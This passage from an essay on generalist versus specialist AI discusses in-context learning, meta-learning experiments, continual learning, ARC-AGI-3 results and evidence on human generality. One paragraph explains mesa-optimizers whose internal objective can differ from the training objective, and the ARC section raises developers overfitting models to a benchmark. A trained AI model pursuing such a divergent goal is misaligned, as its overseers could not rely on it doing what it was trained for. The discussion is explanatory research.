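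The argument is sound when tasks have little in common. Suppose a network has 10 units of capacity and each of two tasks needs 6. A network that learns only one task has capacity left over, but one that learns both needs 12 units, so it cannot learn both fully. If the tasks have 4 units in common, though, the shared network needs only 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 and can learn both without loss. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that related tasks can help each other, so the disagreement is about how much the tasks people care about overlap. Gato's results suggest that the overlap varies a great deal, from the block-stacking robot to Boxing.

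Training data can be scarce as well as capacity. The robot that learned to put blue on green had few demonstrations, but its earlier training on other tasks made up for the shortage. A specialist trained only on its own task gets no such help. This favours generalists most where examples are hard to collect, as in robotics and much of science.

Another objection is that Goldfeder and colleagues compare a specialist and a generalist with equal resources, whereas a company can spread the cost of a general model over millions of customers with different needs. It can then afford to train a much larger model than anyone would build for a single job. A specialist that would do better at equal cost would still lose to a generalist that cost a hundred times as much. But a large model can be expensive to run, and a hospital that reads the same kind of scan all day may prefer a small system that does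 only that.

Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns performance averaged over all possible functions and so doesn't show whether translation and programming can share a network. They note that planning problems can become intractable in the worst case, and that an agent restricted to certain environments can avoid the worst cases by exploiting the structure of those environments. But a broad agent can exploit structure too, and it need not solve the hardest problem in every environment to be useful in most of them.

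Goldfeder and colleagues also discuss large language models that send each piece of input through only some of their weights, so different parts of the network handle different inputs. They regard this as specialisation inside an apparently general model, and allow that a broad system organised this way might match a protein specialist. This concession is sensible, but it changes the conclusion. If specialised parts can work inside one product, limited resources are a reason to divide up the network, and the product can remain broad.

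#### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but methods that relied on search and learning, and could use ever more computing power, eventually overtook those programs in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson was bitter because the researchers' hard-won knowledge mattered less than they had hoped.

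People often cite the essay as a reason to build broad systems. Reed and colleagues do so to explain why they wanted a single network for everything, saying that generic models have tended to overtake approaches designed for one domain. Goldfeder and colleagues favour specialists, but say they agree with Sutton too. They distinguish *domain knowledge*, which is what engineers know about a subject and build into a system, from *domain specialisation*, which is training the system on that subject alone. As computing power grows, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but that system could still benefit from training on proteins alone.

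AlphaZero shows that a general learning procedure can produce a narrow system. Stockfish evaluated chess positions using features that people had worked out over decades, and it searched about 70 million positions per second. AlphaZero had no such features and searched 80,000 positions per second, yet it won their match without losing a game. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" would lead one to expect this win, but the winning system could play only chess.

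The lesson gives some indirect support to broad systems. If developers no longer need expert knowledge of each subject, they can add a subject to a network's training by adding data, which is far less work than designing another specialist system. Whether the network then matches a specialist depends on how much the subjects share and how many weights the network has. Sutton's examples do not settle whether it will, because they mostly concern one task at a time.

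## Trained systems that can learn new tasks

A large language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. For example, someone might invent the words "blick" for doubling a number and "dax" for adding three, show the model "4 blick = 8", "4 dax = 7" and "5 blick = 10", and then ask for "6 dax". The model can answer 9, although its training text never used the words this way and none of its weights change while it answers. The trained system is therefore itself a learning procedure, and one can ask both what it can already do and how wide a range of problems it can learn.

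### Outer and inner learning

Researchers call this kind of training *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes it as two processes. The *outer* process is ordinary training, which changes the weights over many tasks. The *inner* process adapts to a single task. In a language model, the inner process uses the text in the context, and the weights stay fixed.

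A network that predicts coin tosses is about the simplest example. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. If the network is flexible enough and training goes perfectly, it will end up weighing each coin by how well it fits the tosses so far:

probability of the next toss = Σ (current weight of each coin) × (that coin's probability for the toss)

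Before any toss, the weights are equal and the predicted probability of heads is 0.75. After three heads in a row, the two-headed coin has a weight of 8/9 and the prediction rises to 17/18, or about 0.94. A single tail rules out the two-headed coin, so the prediction falls to 0.5 and stays there. The outer process may need thousands of sequences to produce this behaviour, but the finished network can identify a coin within a few tosses.

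The example also shows how narrow an inner learner can be, since its inductive bias comes from its training tasks. The network's training included no coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so if it is given one, it will predict 0.5 after the first tail and never improve.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced related terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training algorithm the *base optimizer* and the score it improves the *base objective*. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the system. A trained network that does this is a *mesa-optimizer*, and its internal objective is the *mesa-objective*. The two objectives can differ. For example, a network trained to find the exits of mazes in which every exit is green might instead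 search for routes to green things.

An inner learner need not be a mesa-optimizer. The coin predictor learns from the tosses, but it only multiplies and adds. Conversely, a chess network that searched through possible moves internally would be a mesa-optimizer even if it learned nothing during the game.

### From memorising to learning

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) investigates when training produces a network that can itself learn unfamiliar tasks. Kirsch and colleagues count a trained network as a learner if its predictions improve as it receives more labelled examples.

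The main source of tasks was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task applied one random transformation to the pixels of every image and shuffled the labels, so that all the 3s might be labeled "7". A transformer then received a sequence of images from one task and predicted each image's label before receiving the correct one. Because each task paired shapes and labels differently, a network new to a task could succeed only by learning from the earlier images in the sequence.

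As Kirsch and colleagues increased the number of training tasks, the networks passed through three phases. They told these apart by comparing accuracy at the start and end of a sequence:

| Phase | On a familiar task | On a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising | Accurate from the first image | Fails |
| Identifying | Improves as examples arrive | Fails |
| Learning | Improves as examples arrive | Improves as examples arrive |

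In the middle phase, the network uses the examples only to identify which of its stored tasks it has been given, much as the coin predictor does. The general learner appeared only in sufficiently large networks trained on at least 8,192 tasks. An ordinary classifier, trained as a control, received one image at a time. The number of tasks it could fit grew roughly in proportion to its size, but it never succeeded on a new task.

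They then tested the learner on images unlike its training data. Each network had trained only on transformed MNIST tasks, and received 99 labelled examples before predicting the label of the hundredth image. Every data set has ten classes, so guessing would be right 10% of the time:

| Method | MNIST digits | Clothing | Japanese characters | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
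| Transformer, learning in context | 73.7% | 62.2% | 53.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| LSTM, an older network design, learning in context | 25.4% | 28.1% | 18.1% | 12.1% | 11.1% |
| Gradient descent, one update per example | 70.3% | 50.8% | 37.9% | 14.8% | 10.2% |

The transformer had trained only on digits, but it learned to classify images of clothing from 99 examples better than gradient descent, a standard human-designed algorithm. The comparison favours the transformer, because gradient descent normally makes many passes over far more data. On photographs, neither method did much better than guessing. Kirsch and colleagues reached about 45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they first passed the images through a network already trained on photographs. With so few examples, the general learning method evidently needed some knowledge of photographs to be useful.

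The transformer's advantage over the LSTM came mostly from its larger working memory. An LSTM must compress what it has learned from a sequence into a fixed-length list of numbers, while a transformer has access to every earlier example. Across several designs, the size of the working memory predicted learning ability much better than the number of weights did.

Kirsch and colleagues also found that the general learner could be slow to appear. In one run, the loss barely moved for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. Runs with more tasks stayed on this plateau longer, and some had not left it when training ended at 50,000 steps. Using the same arrangement of labels for part of every batch removed the plateau, apparently because the network could memorise something easy first. The researchers suspect that ordinary language also contains easily memorised parts, which might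 help general learning develop.

These experiments raise the question of whether a language model that solves a "new" task in its prompt is learning the task or recognising one from its training text. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) notes that the overlap between pre-training data and test data is hard to measure. It proposes training on several small data sets from separate fields, so that researchers know exactly what a network has seen. The blick-and-dax example is ambiguous in the same way, because it uses new words for the familiar operations of doubling and adding.

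### Training on every kind of program

If training on a wider range of tasks produces a more general learner, one could try training on everything a computer can generate. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried a limited version of this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). Running random programs on a universal computer produces sequences with exactly the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to them. A network trained to predict those sequences would therefore converge on Solomonoff's predictor if it had unlimited capacity and data, and if training always found the best weights.

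The researchers designed a programming language with seven instructions, in which any string of instructions is a valid program. They stopped each program after 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They used about 64 million sequences for training and compared five network designs in three sizes. Larger networks generally predicted better.

Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for these sequences, so Grau-Moya and colleagues compared the networks' loss with an upper bound on the ideal predictor's loss. All the networks had a lower loss than this bound, but the researchers call it loose because it counts only one program for each sequence, even though many programs may print the same sequence. The result therefore doesn't show that any of the networks is close to ideal.

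In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks on sequences of zeros and ones in which each digit depended on a varying number of earlier digits. This allowed a stricter comparison because mathematicians know the best possible predictor for such sequences. The largest transformer matched that predictor, but when the sequences were four times as long as those in training, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs performed better.

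The most direct evidence of generality comes from networks that were trained only on random programs and then tested on 15 tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. The transformers became slightly more accurate at these tasks, so a small amount of what they learned transferred. A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but it almost certainly won't, so the training data contain little that resembles what people want done. Grau-Moya and colleagues think ordinary text has an advantage here, because people wrote it for their own purposes.

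#### What a small training error can hide

Real training only approximates the best predictor, and Li and Teng worked out how much this matters. Let w be the share of training sequences that come from a given source, and η the extra loss, in bits per whole sequence, compared with the best possible predictor. For the perfect predictor, the total squared error on that source is at most about 0.69 × log₂(1/w). For an approximate one, the bound is

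total squared error ≤ 1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

Suppose one training sequence in a million comes from a particular source, and η is only 0.001 bits. The perfect predictor's total error on that source is at most about 14, but the corresponding bound for the approximate predictor is over 1,100.

Li and Teng also show that errors of this order can occur. For example, a source might always print the same sequence, with an opening that other sources hardly ever produce. A network could predict perfectly everywhere except after this opening, where it guesses at random for the next 1,000 digits. Each guess adds one bit of loss, but only one sequence in a million has this opening, so the average loss rises by 0.001 bits. On this source, each guess adds 1/2 to the squared error, for a total of 500.

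The additional error, averaged over all sources in their training proportions, is only of the order of η. A model can therefore score very well on a broad benchmark and fail badly on a rare kind of task. Li and Teng also prove that if no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average error grows at most in proportion to log C + C × η. Adding examples of a rare but important kind of task to the training data reduces C, which gives a mathematical reason for fine-tuning on such tasks.

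Some limits would remain however long training lasted. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg's finding that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a chapter on the approach, also denies that there is a universal learning method. Li and Teng's theorem is compatible with this because it applies only when η is finite, in which case the total error is finite too. Every computable predictor has an infinite total error on a source built to contradict it at every step, so η can't be finite for a computable predictor measured against Solomonoff's over unlimited sequences. It can be finite when the sources or the sequences are limited, as in Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiments.

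### A text model that compresses images and speech

Grau-Moya's team at Google DeepMind trained networks specifically to be general predictors. Some of the same researchers also tested whether ordinary text training has a similar effect. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used language models to compress data, since better predictions produce smaller files. Goldblum and colleagues' experiments with labels relied on the same principle.

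They cut photographs into grey patches of 32 by 64 pixels, and recorded speech into pieces of the same size, 2,048 bytes. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, then predicted each piece from beginning to end. It had trained mainly on web pages, books and code. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better:

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Photographs | Speech |
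|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose compressor | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, designed for audio | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly better results for Chinchilla, 43.4% for photographs and 16.4% for speech, but Chinchilla beats PNG and FLAC on either set of figures. The standard compressors had an advantage in this table because they could use whole files, while Chinchilla started afresh with each piece.

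Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning. Compression improved over the course of each piece while the weights stayed fixed, so the model was picking up regularities from the bytes it had already received. Those regularities may be quite simple. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and a predictor that uses this will save a lot of space without recognising anything in the picture. The experiment is good evidence that the model can adapt to unfamiliar kinds of data, but it doesn't show that Chinchilla understands images.

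The percentages also exclude the size of the model. Chinchilla's weights take up about 140 gigabytes, while each data set was one gigabyte, so the model would be useless as a compressor at this scale. In Chollet's terms, it already contained an enormous amount of information before each new task.

The small transformer made photographs and speech more than twice as large, so learning to predict text does not always produce a general predictor. A follow-up study, *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024), also found that small transformers could not beat standard compressors on a kind of data missing from their training. One small network trained on text, images and audio together could compress all three, with only a slight loss in performance on each. Networks of this size were general only across the kinds of data they had trained on, whereas Chinchilla could also compress other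 kinds.

### Making the learning last

In-context learning lasts only as long as the context. A model may work out a company's unusual filing system during one conversation, but it will start the next without that knowledge unless someone supplies the earlier text or notes about it. The amount a model can learn this way is also limited. Kirsch and colleagues point out that ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of examples, while a transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length.

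Continual learning requires a change that persists after deployment. The obvious method is to keep training the weights, but new learning can overwrite old learning, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. In the earlier example of a network with one weight, the best value was 1 for one game and −1 for the other. If the network trains on the first game and then only on the second, the weight moves from 1 to −1, and the squared error on the first game rises from 0 to 4.

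Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn new tasks, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two kinds of photograph. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. Forgetting can't explain the decline, because they tested each network on the task it had just practised. Networks stayed able to learn when trained with the researchers' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, which keeps resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values.

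Those networks were small and started from random weights. With large language models, researchers have focused more on forgetting. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, taught a model new facts and then measured its score on general-knowledge questions. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights cut that score by 89%, and training a small set of added weights cut it by 71%. Their method gives the network a large bank of memory slots and updates only the slots that the network uses more for the new facts than for other text. The model learned the new facts equally well, and its general-knowledge score fell by 11%.

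*Self-Adapting Language Models*, by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025), describes a model that reads a passage, writes study notes and fine-tunes on them. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. The model answered 32.7% of questions correctly before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, while fine-tuning on its notes raised it to 39.7%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded notes leading to better answers then raised the score to 47.0%. However, the model's accuracy on earlier passages declined as it studied more of them.

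A 2026 method uses what a model learns in context to train its weights, so that the learning lasts. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues give one copy of a model a demonstration in its prompt and train a second copy to respond the same way without the demonstration. They report better results on new tasks than ordinary fine-tuning, with much less forgetting.

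Developers can also change the weights temporarily. In *test-time training*, a system fine-tunes on the examples of a single puzzle just before solving it. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on Chollet's ARC puzzles, systems that do all their puzzle-specific learning at test time can outperform pre-trained models. The system changes its weights after deployment but need not keep the change for the next puzzle.

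These results all concern collections of facts, short passages or a handful of skills. They show that forgetting depends heavily on the training method and is not an inevitable result of changing the weights. They are weaker evidence about whether a model could keep improving through years of varied work.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test learning within a task. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions, so a player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 environments.

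The scoring rewards players who learn a game in few moves. For each level that the AI completes,

score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the benchmark's makers, treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning. The two are closely related, but an agent can also save actions by planning better with what it already knows, and the formula doesn't count the time it spends thinking between moves.

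*ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), which introduced the benchmark, described it as the only unsaturated test of its kind. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model when the benchmark was released, scored 0.50% after a rescoring in April. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, according to Alberto's July newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on September 3.

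#### Two scores from one set of weights

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day. The difference is in the *harness*, the program that passes the game's state to the model and carries out the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness preserves only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

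The two headline scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. Comparing them at the same setting makes little difference to the conclusion:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns come from the same model, so what it learned in training can't explain the gap. The harnesses differ in how much of the model's work on the current game they keep for the next move. Much of the learning in these games therefore happens in the retained reasoning and notes. This would explain why extra reasoning helps so much on the Standard harness, where the model may have to work out again what it has lost, and hardly at all on the other harness. The result also agrees with Kirsch and colleagues' finding that working memory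 limits an inner learner more than the number of weights does.

An earlier OpenAI model shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when OpenAI preserved its reasoning and condensed old context. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the score tripled, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games. According to OpenAI, no leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

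A harness can also contain all or much of the solution. The Decoder reports that in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. In the first game, the engineers had done the learning. Chollet objects to harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of it, but accepts general memory settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

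If a trained system consists of weights and the program that runs them, Astra with the Standard harness and Astra with the Provider Adapter are two systems with the same weights. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies under equal conditions. The Provider Adapter score better indicates what a customer with the right settings could get from Astra, and it disproves the claim that a model with fixed weights can't learn an unfamiliar game efficiently. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

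#### How unfamiliar the games are

Developers who trained models after March 2026 knew what ARC-AGI-3 looked like, so they could have trained on similar games without copying any of the hidden ones. The hidden games would then be new to the model, even though its developers had some idea what to expect. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers had overfitted to earlier versions of the benchmark as training data came to target them.

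The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes an independent test of Opus 5 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and its Witness score was statistically tied with those of two other models. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on puzzles of the same genre, but he can't tell from his benchmark what training data Anthropic used.

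The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% may therefore reflect partly better learning and partly training that made the games more familiar. Astra's behaviour gives some support to better learning. ARC Prize reports that Astra wrote down the rules of each game as logical statements and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves, a method that would be useful well beyond one genre. A strong result on a very different private benchmark would be stronger evidence of better learning.

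### Frozen skills and general intelligence

Some sceptics about AGI argue that no collection of fixed skills amounts to general intelligence, which they define as the ability to learn new things quickly from little experience. Current systems, they say, learn slowly from vast amounts of data and then stop learning, and more training adds skills without making them learn faster. Because the world keeps changing, such a system will always be competent at an earlier version of a job. For example, some members of the public learned to beat OpenAI Five, which couldn't adapt to the way they played.

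The argument works well against OpenAI Five and AlphaZero, but a language model's skills aren't necessarily fixed just because its weights are. The coin predictor has fixed weights and still changes its predictions as evidence arrives, and Kirsch and colleagues' transformer learned to classify images of clothing after training only on digits. Their network memorised until it was trained on more tasks, and then it began to learn, so extra training can produce a faster learner. Astra's results show the same ability in much more complicated tasks.

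The comparison of speeds leaves out pre-training, which used far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This omission matters for Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency. It matters less to someone deciding whether to use the model for a new task, since the developer has already paid for the pre-training. It matters most in fields such as psychotherapy or private negotiation, where few records exist to train on and a system that learns slowly can't compensate with more data.

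Another version of the objection is that a language model would have to discover its inner learner's methods during training and carry them out with operations that suit them poorly. Human researchers built such methods into other systems, giving DQN a store of past experiences to replay and AlphaZero a procedure for searching through moves. The objection was serious for models that produced an answer directly, but it is weaker now that models can write out long chains of reasoning, keep notes and run code, which together provide a memory and a way to search.

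OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture. If that is right, it refutes another claim made by sceptics, that systems trained on existing text never produce a correct new idea. Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI, however, because a proof can be checked without new experience of the world.

The sceptics' strongest remaining objection is that a model with fixed weights doesn't accumulate knowledge as a person does. A person who starts a job learns the habits of colleagues, the history of old decisions and the exceptions to the written rules, and remembers them years later. The model has to fit the equivalent knowledge into its context or look it up in notes. Defenders reply that good notes may be enough for many jobs, and that developers can retrain the model on what its users have taught it. Defenders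 who give the second reply accept part of the objection, because the lasting learning then happens in the developer's training process and not in the released model.

The disagreement is partly about whether to define AGI by what a system can do or by its ability to learn. It is also about how far notes, long contexts and occasional retraining can replace continual learning, which is an empirical question. ARC-AGI-3 can't be used to measure this because the Standard harness carries notes forward only within one environment. A better test would give a model the same job for several months and measure whether it handles new cases better at the end than at the beginning. Running the test once with notes alone and once with regular weight updates would show how much the frozen weights limit the model.

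## Whether human intelligence is general, and in what sense

People go on learning for decades, and many definitions of AGI use them as the model of a general intelligence. But someone who calls humans general may be describing any of four things:

| Level | Closest equivalent in machine learning | What "general" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution by natural selection | A search for good designs, including designs for learners | It can produce many kinds of organism |
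| The brain's learning procedure | A learning procedure | It can acquire skills that evolution never selected for |
| One adult's skills | A trained system | The adult can do many different tasks |
| A society's accumulated culture | Training data, plus a large collection of trained systems | Its members can do a huge range of tasks between them |

Evolution is general by any standard, since it produced bats, oak trees and people. But it also produced tapeworms, whose abilities are narrow, so its generality doesn't show how broad any one animal's abilities are. The disputes are about the other three levels.

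### Ferrets that see with the auditory cortex

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has separate areas for sight and hearing. If both areas learn in the same way, the hearing area should be able to handle images that reach it early enough in life. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this in newborn ferrets by redirecting nerve fibres from the eye to a relay station that normally passes sound signals to the auditory cortex.

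Patches of the auditory cortex in these animals came to respond to lines at particular angles, as patches of the visual cortex normally do (Makin and Krakauer, 2023, *Against cortical reorganisation*). *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur) reported that the resulting map was less orderly than a normal one. The researchers had not touched the connections within the cortex, so the unusual input must have changed how those connections developed.

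These recordings couldn't show whether the ferrets saw the light or heard it. According to Georgia State University's page on the work of Sarah Pallas, one of the researchers, scientists had thought that activity in the auditory cortex would always produce a sensation of sound, just as pressing on a closed eyelid produces flashes of light.

In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Pallas and Sur published a test on ferrets with only one half of the brain rewired. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how the researchers trained each ferret to go left when a light appeared to the normal half of its brain and right when it heard a sound. They then presented a light to the rewired half. A ferret that experienced this light as a sound should have gone right, but the animals went left.

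The researchers also checked which part of the brain the ferrets were using. Destroying the normal visual relay station made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex left the animals much worse at detecting light, though not at detecting sound. With the rewired pathway, the ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from finer ones, although their vision was less sharp than normal.

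Makin and Krakauer accept these results but doubt that the auditory cortex learned a new kind of computation. The ferrets only had to detect a light, not recognise the angle of a line, and the auditory cortex already detects signals. Makin and Krakauer argue more broadly that no area of the cortex can take on an unrelated function, even early in life. One of their examples comes from mice, which have a separate patch of cortex for each whisker. After a stroke destroyed one patch, neighbouring cells that had responded to other whiskers did not start responding to that patch's whisker. The only change was in cells that had already responded to it, and their responses grew stronger only when researchers plucked out all the other whiskers.

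This is a good reason to doubt that every part of the brain can learn everything, but a weaker reason to doubt that the auditory and visual areas share a learning procedure. The ferret researchers thought the simplest explanation was that the brain's primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever signals they receive. Makin and Krakauer quote this in support of their view, but it also describes a procedure that works on more than one kind of data. The evidence covers only sensory signals, so it doesn't show that the same procedure would suffice for grammar or planning.

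Adults can also learn to use signals that humans did not evolve to interpret. In 1969 Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues connected a television camera to 400 vibrating points in the back of a chair. Blind people who sat in the chair and controlled the camera learned to recognise objects from the patterns on their skin. This is called *sensory substitution*. Makin and Krakauer would attribute such cases to abilities the brain already had, since much of the cortex responds to several senses.

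### What rats connect with sickness

Many psychologists once believed that learning follows the same laws in every animal and for every pair of events. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015), this *general-process learning theory* implied that researchers could discover the laws in any standard experiment, such as one with rats pressing levers. John Garcia found evidence against the theory while studying low doses of radiation. His rats drank less than usual in the radiation chamber, where the water came in plastic bottles, but not in their home cages, where it came in glass ones. He suspected they had connected a slight taste of plastic with feeling ill.

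Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, tested which cues rats associate with illness and which with electric shock. Their rats drank sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise with every lick. Some then became sick from radiation or a lithium injection, and others received a shock to the feet. When the experimenters later presented the cues separately, the rats that had been sick avoided the sweet taste much more than the light and noise. The shocked rats did the opposite. If the taste had just been easier to notice, both groups would have avoided it.

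Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper and that he repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. The rats associated size with shock and taste with sickness.

The original experiment had no control groups, which left another possible explanation. Sickness might make a rat wary of all tastes for a while, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises, without the rat learning any connection. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but wear off, within five minutes after a shock and within six hours after lithium-induced sickness.

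Miller and Domjan then designed an experiment that these effects couldn't explain. Each rat experienced its cue and the consequence together only once. The next day it received the other punishment, so all the trained rats had been both sick and shocked before the test on day six:

| Cue | What followed on day 1 | Day 2 | Result on day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Shock | Lithium | Almost complete avoidance |
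| Light | Lithium | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Sweet taste | Lithium | Shock | Almost complete avoidance |
| Sweet taste | Shock | Lithium | No sign of learning |

Two further groups received harmless salt water instead of either punishment, for comparison.

This is strong evidence of a built-in inductive bias. A rat can't tell from a single bout of sickness which earlier event caused it, so a rat that learns from one experience must favour some causes in advance. Food often makes rats sick and lights don't, so the bias is useful in nature but a handicap in a laboratory where light predicts sickness. The bias isn't absolute. Domjan notes that rats have learned to connect taste with shock under quite different conditions.

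The rat and ferret results are compatible because a procedure can work on both sight and sound and still learn some connections much more easily than others.

### Built-in modules and modules that develop

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in the 1980s and 1990s that natural selection would not have produced a mind that relied on general-purpose learning. Their argument, set out in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) and related papers, has three main parts.

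- Different problems have different standards of success. A good choice of food and a good choice of mate have almost nothing in common except their effect on the number of surviving descendants, and that result comes too late for anyone to learn from.
- Some useful facts don't show up within one lifetime. The harm from mating with close relatives, for example, is a statistical pattern across many families and generations.
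- A learner without guidance faces too many possibilities. If there are ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million plans to try, and most of them would be useless or dangerous.

They concluded that the mind contains many mechanisms specialised for particular problems, such as choosing food or detecting cheats.

These arguments are convincing against a learner with no built-in preferences, but they don't rule out a general learner with several built-in rewards. Hunger, pain and disgust could train the same procedure on different problems long before the effect of its behaviour on the number of descendants became clear. Tooby and Cosmides would count such rewards as specialised machinery, so the disagreement narrows to how much of the other machinery is specialised.

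In *Beyond Modularity* (1992), the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith accepted that adult minds contain *modules*, fast and specialised systems for tasks such as recognising faces, but argued that many of them may be the result of development rather than its starting point. For example, one part of the infant brain might be only slightly better suited to faces than the parts around it. It would then handle more faces, improve with practice and gradually lose its ability to do other things.

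Reading shows that learning can produce a specialized brain region. Literate adults have a small region of cortex that responds strongly to written words. Evolution can't have built a module for reading, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people couldn't read until recently. But the region is in much the same place in most readers, so the brain's existing structure seems to influence where the skill develops.

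Karmiloff-Smith also compared people with two genetic conditions, Williams syndrome and Down syndrome. Adults with Williams syndrome usually have better language than adults with Down syndrome but are worse with numbers. In 1999 Sarah Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues reported that toddlers with Williams syndrome were better than those with Down syndrome at telling small quantities apart, and had no advantage in vocabulary. The adult pattern had therefore developed over time, so it was a poor guide to the abilities the children started with, and weak evidence that their genes had spared a language module and damaged a number module.

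### How far an adult's skills transfer

Learning one skill usually does little for distant ones. Psychologists call an improvement in a loosely related skill *far transfer*. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet looked for it by combining the results of many experiments in which children learned chess or music, or practised memory tasks. They expressed each difference between trained and untrained children as

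effect size = (average of the trained group − average of the control group) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the children's scores vary. An effect of 0 means the training made no difference. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.34 means the average trained child scores higher than 63% of untrained children, instead of 50%.

| Training | Skills tested | Effect size | Share of untrained children whom the average trained child would beat |
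|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills | 0.34 | 63% |
| Music | Academic and general cognitive skills | 0.16 | 56% |
| Working memory | Similar memory tasks | 0.46 | 68% |
| Working memory | Reasoning, attention and school subjects | 0.12 | 55% |

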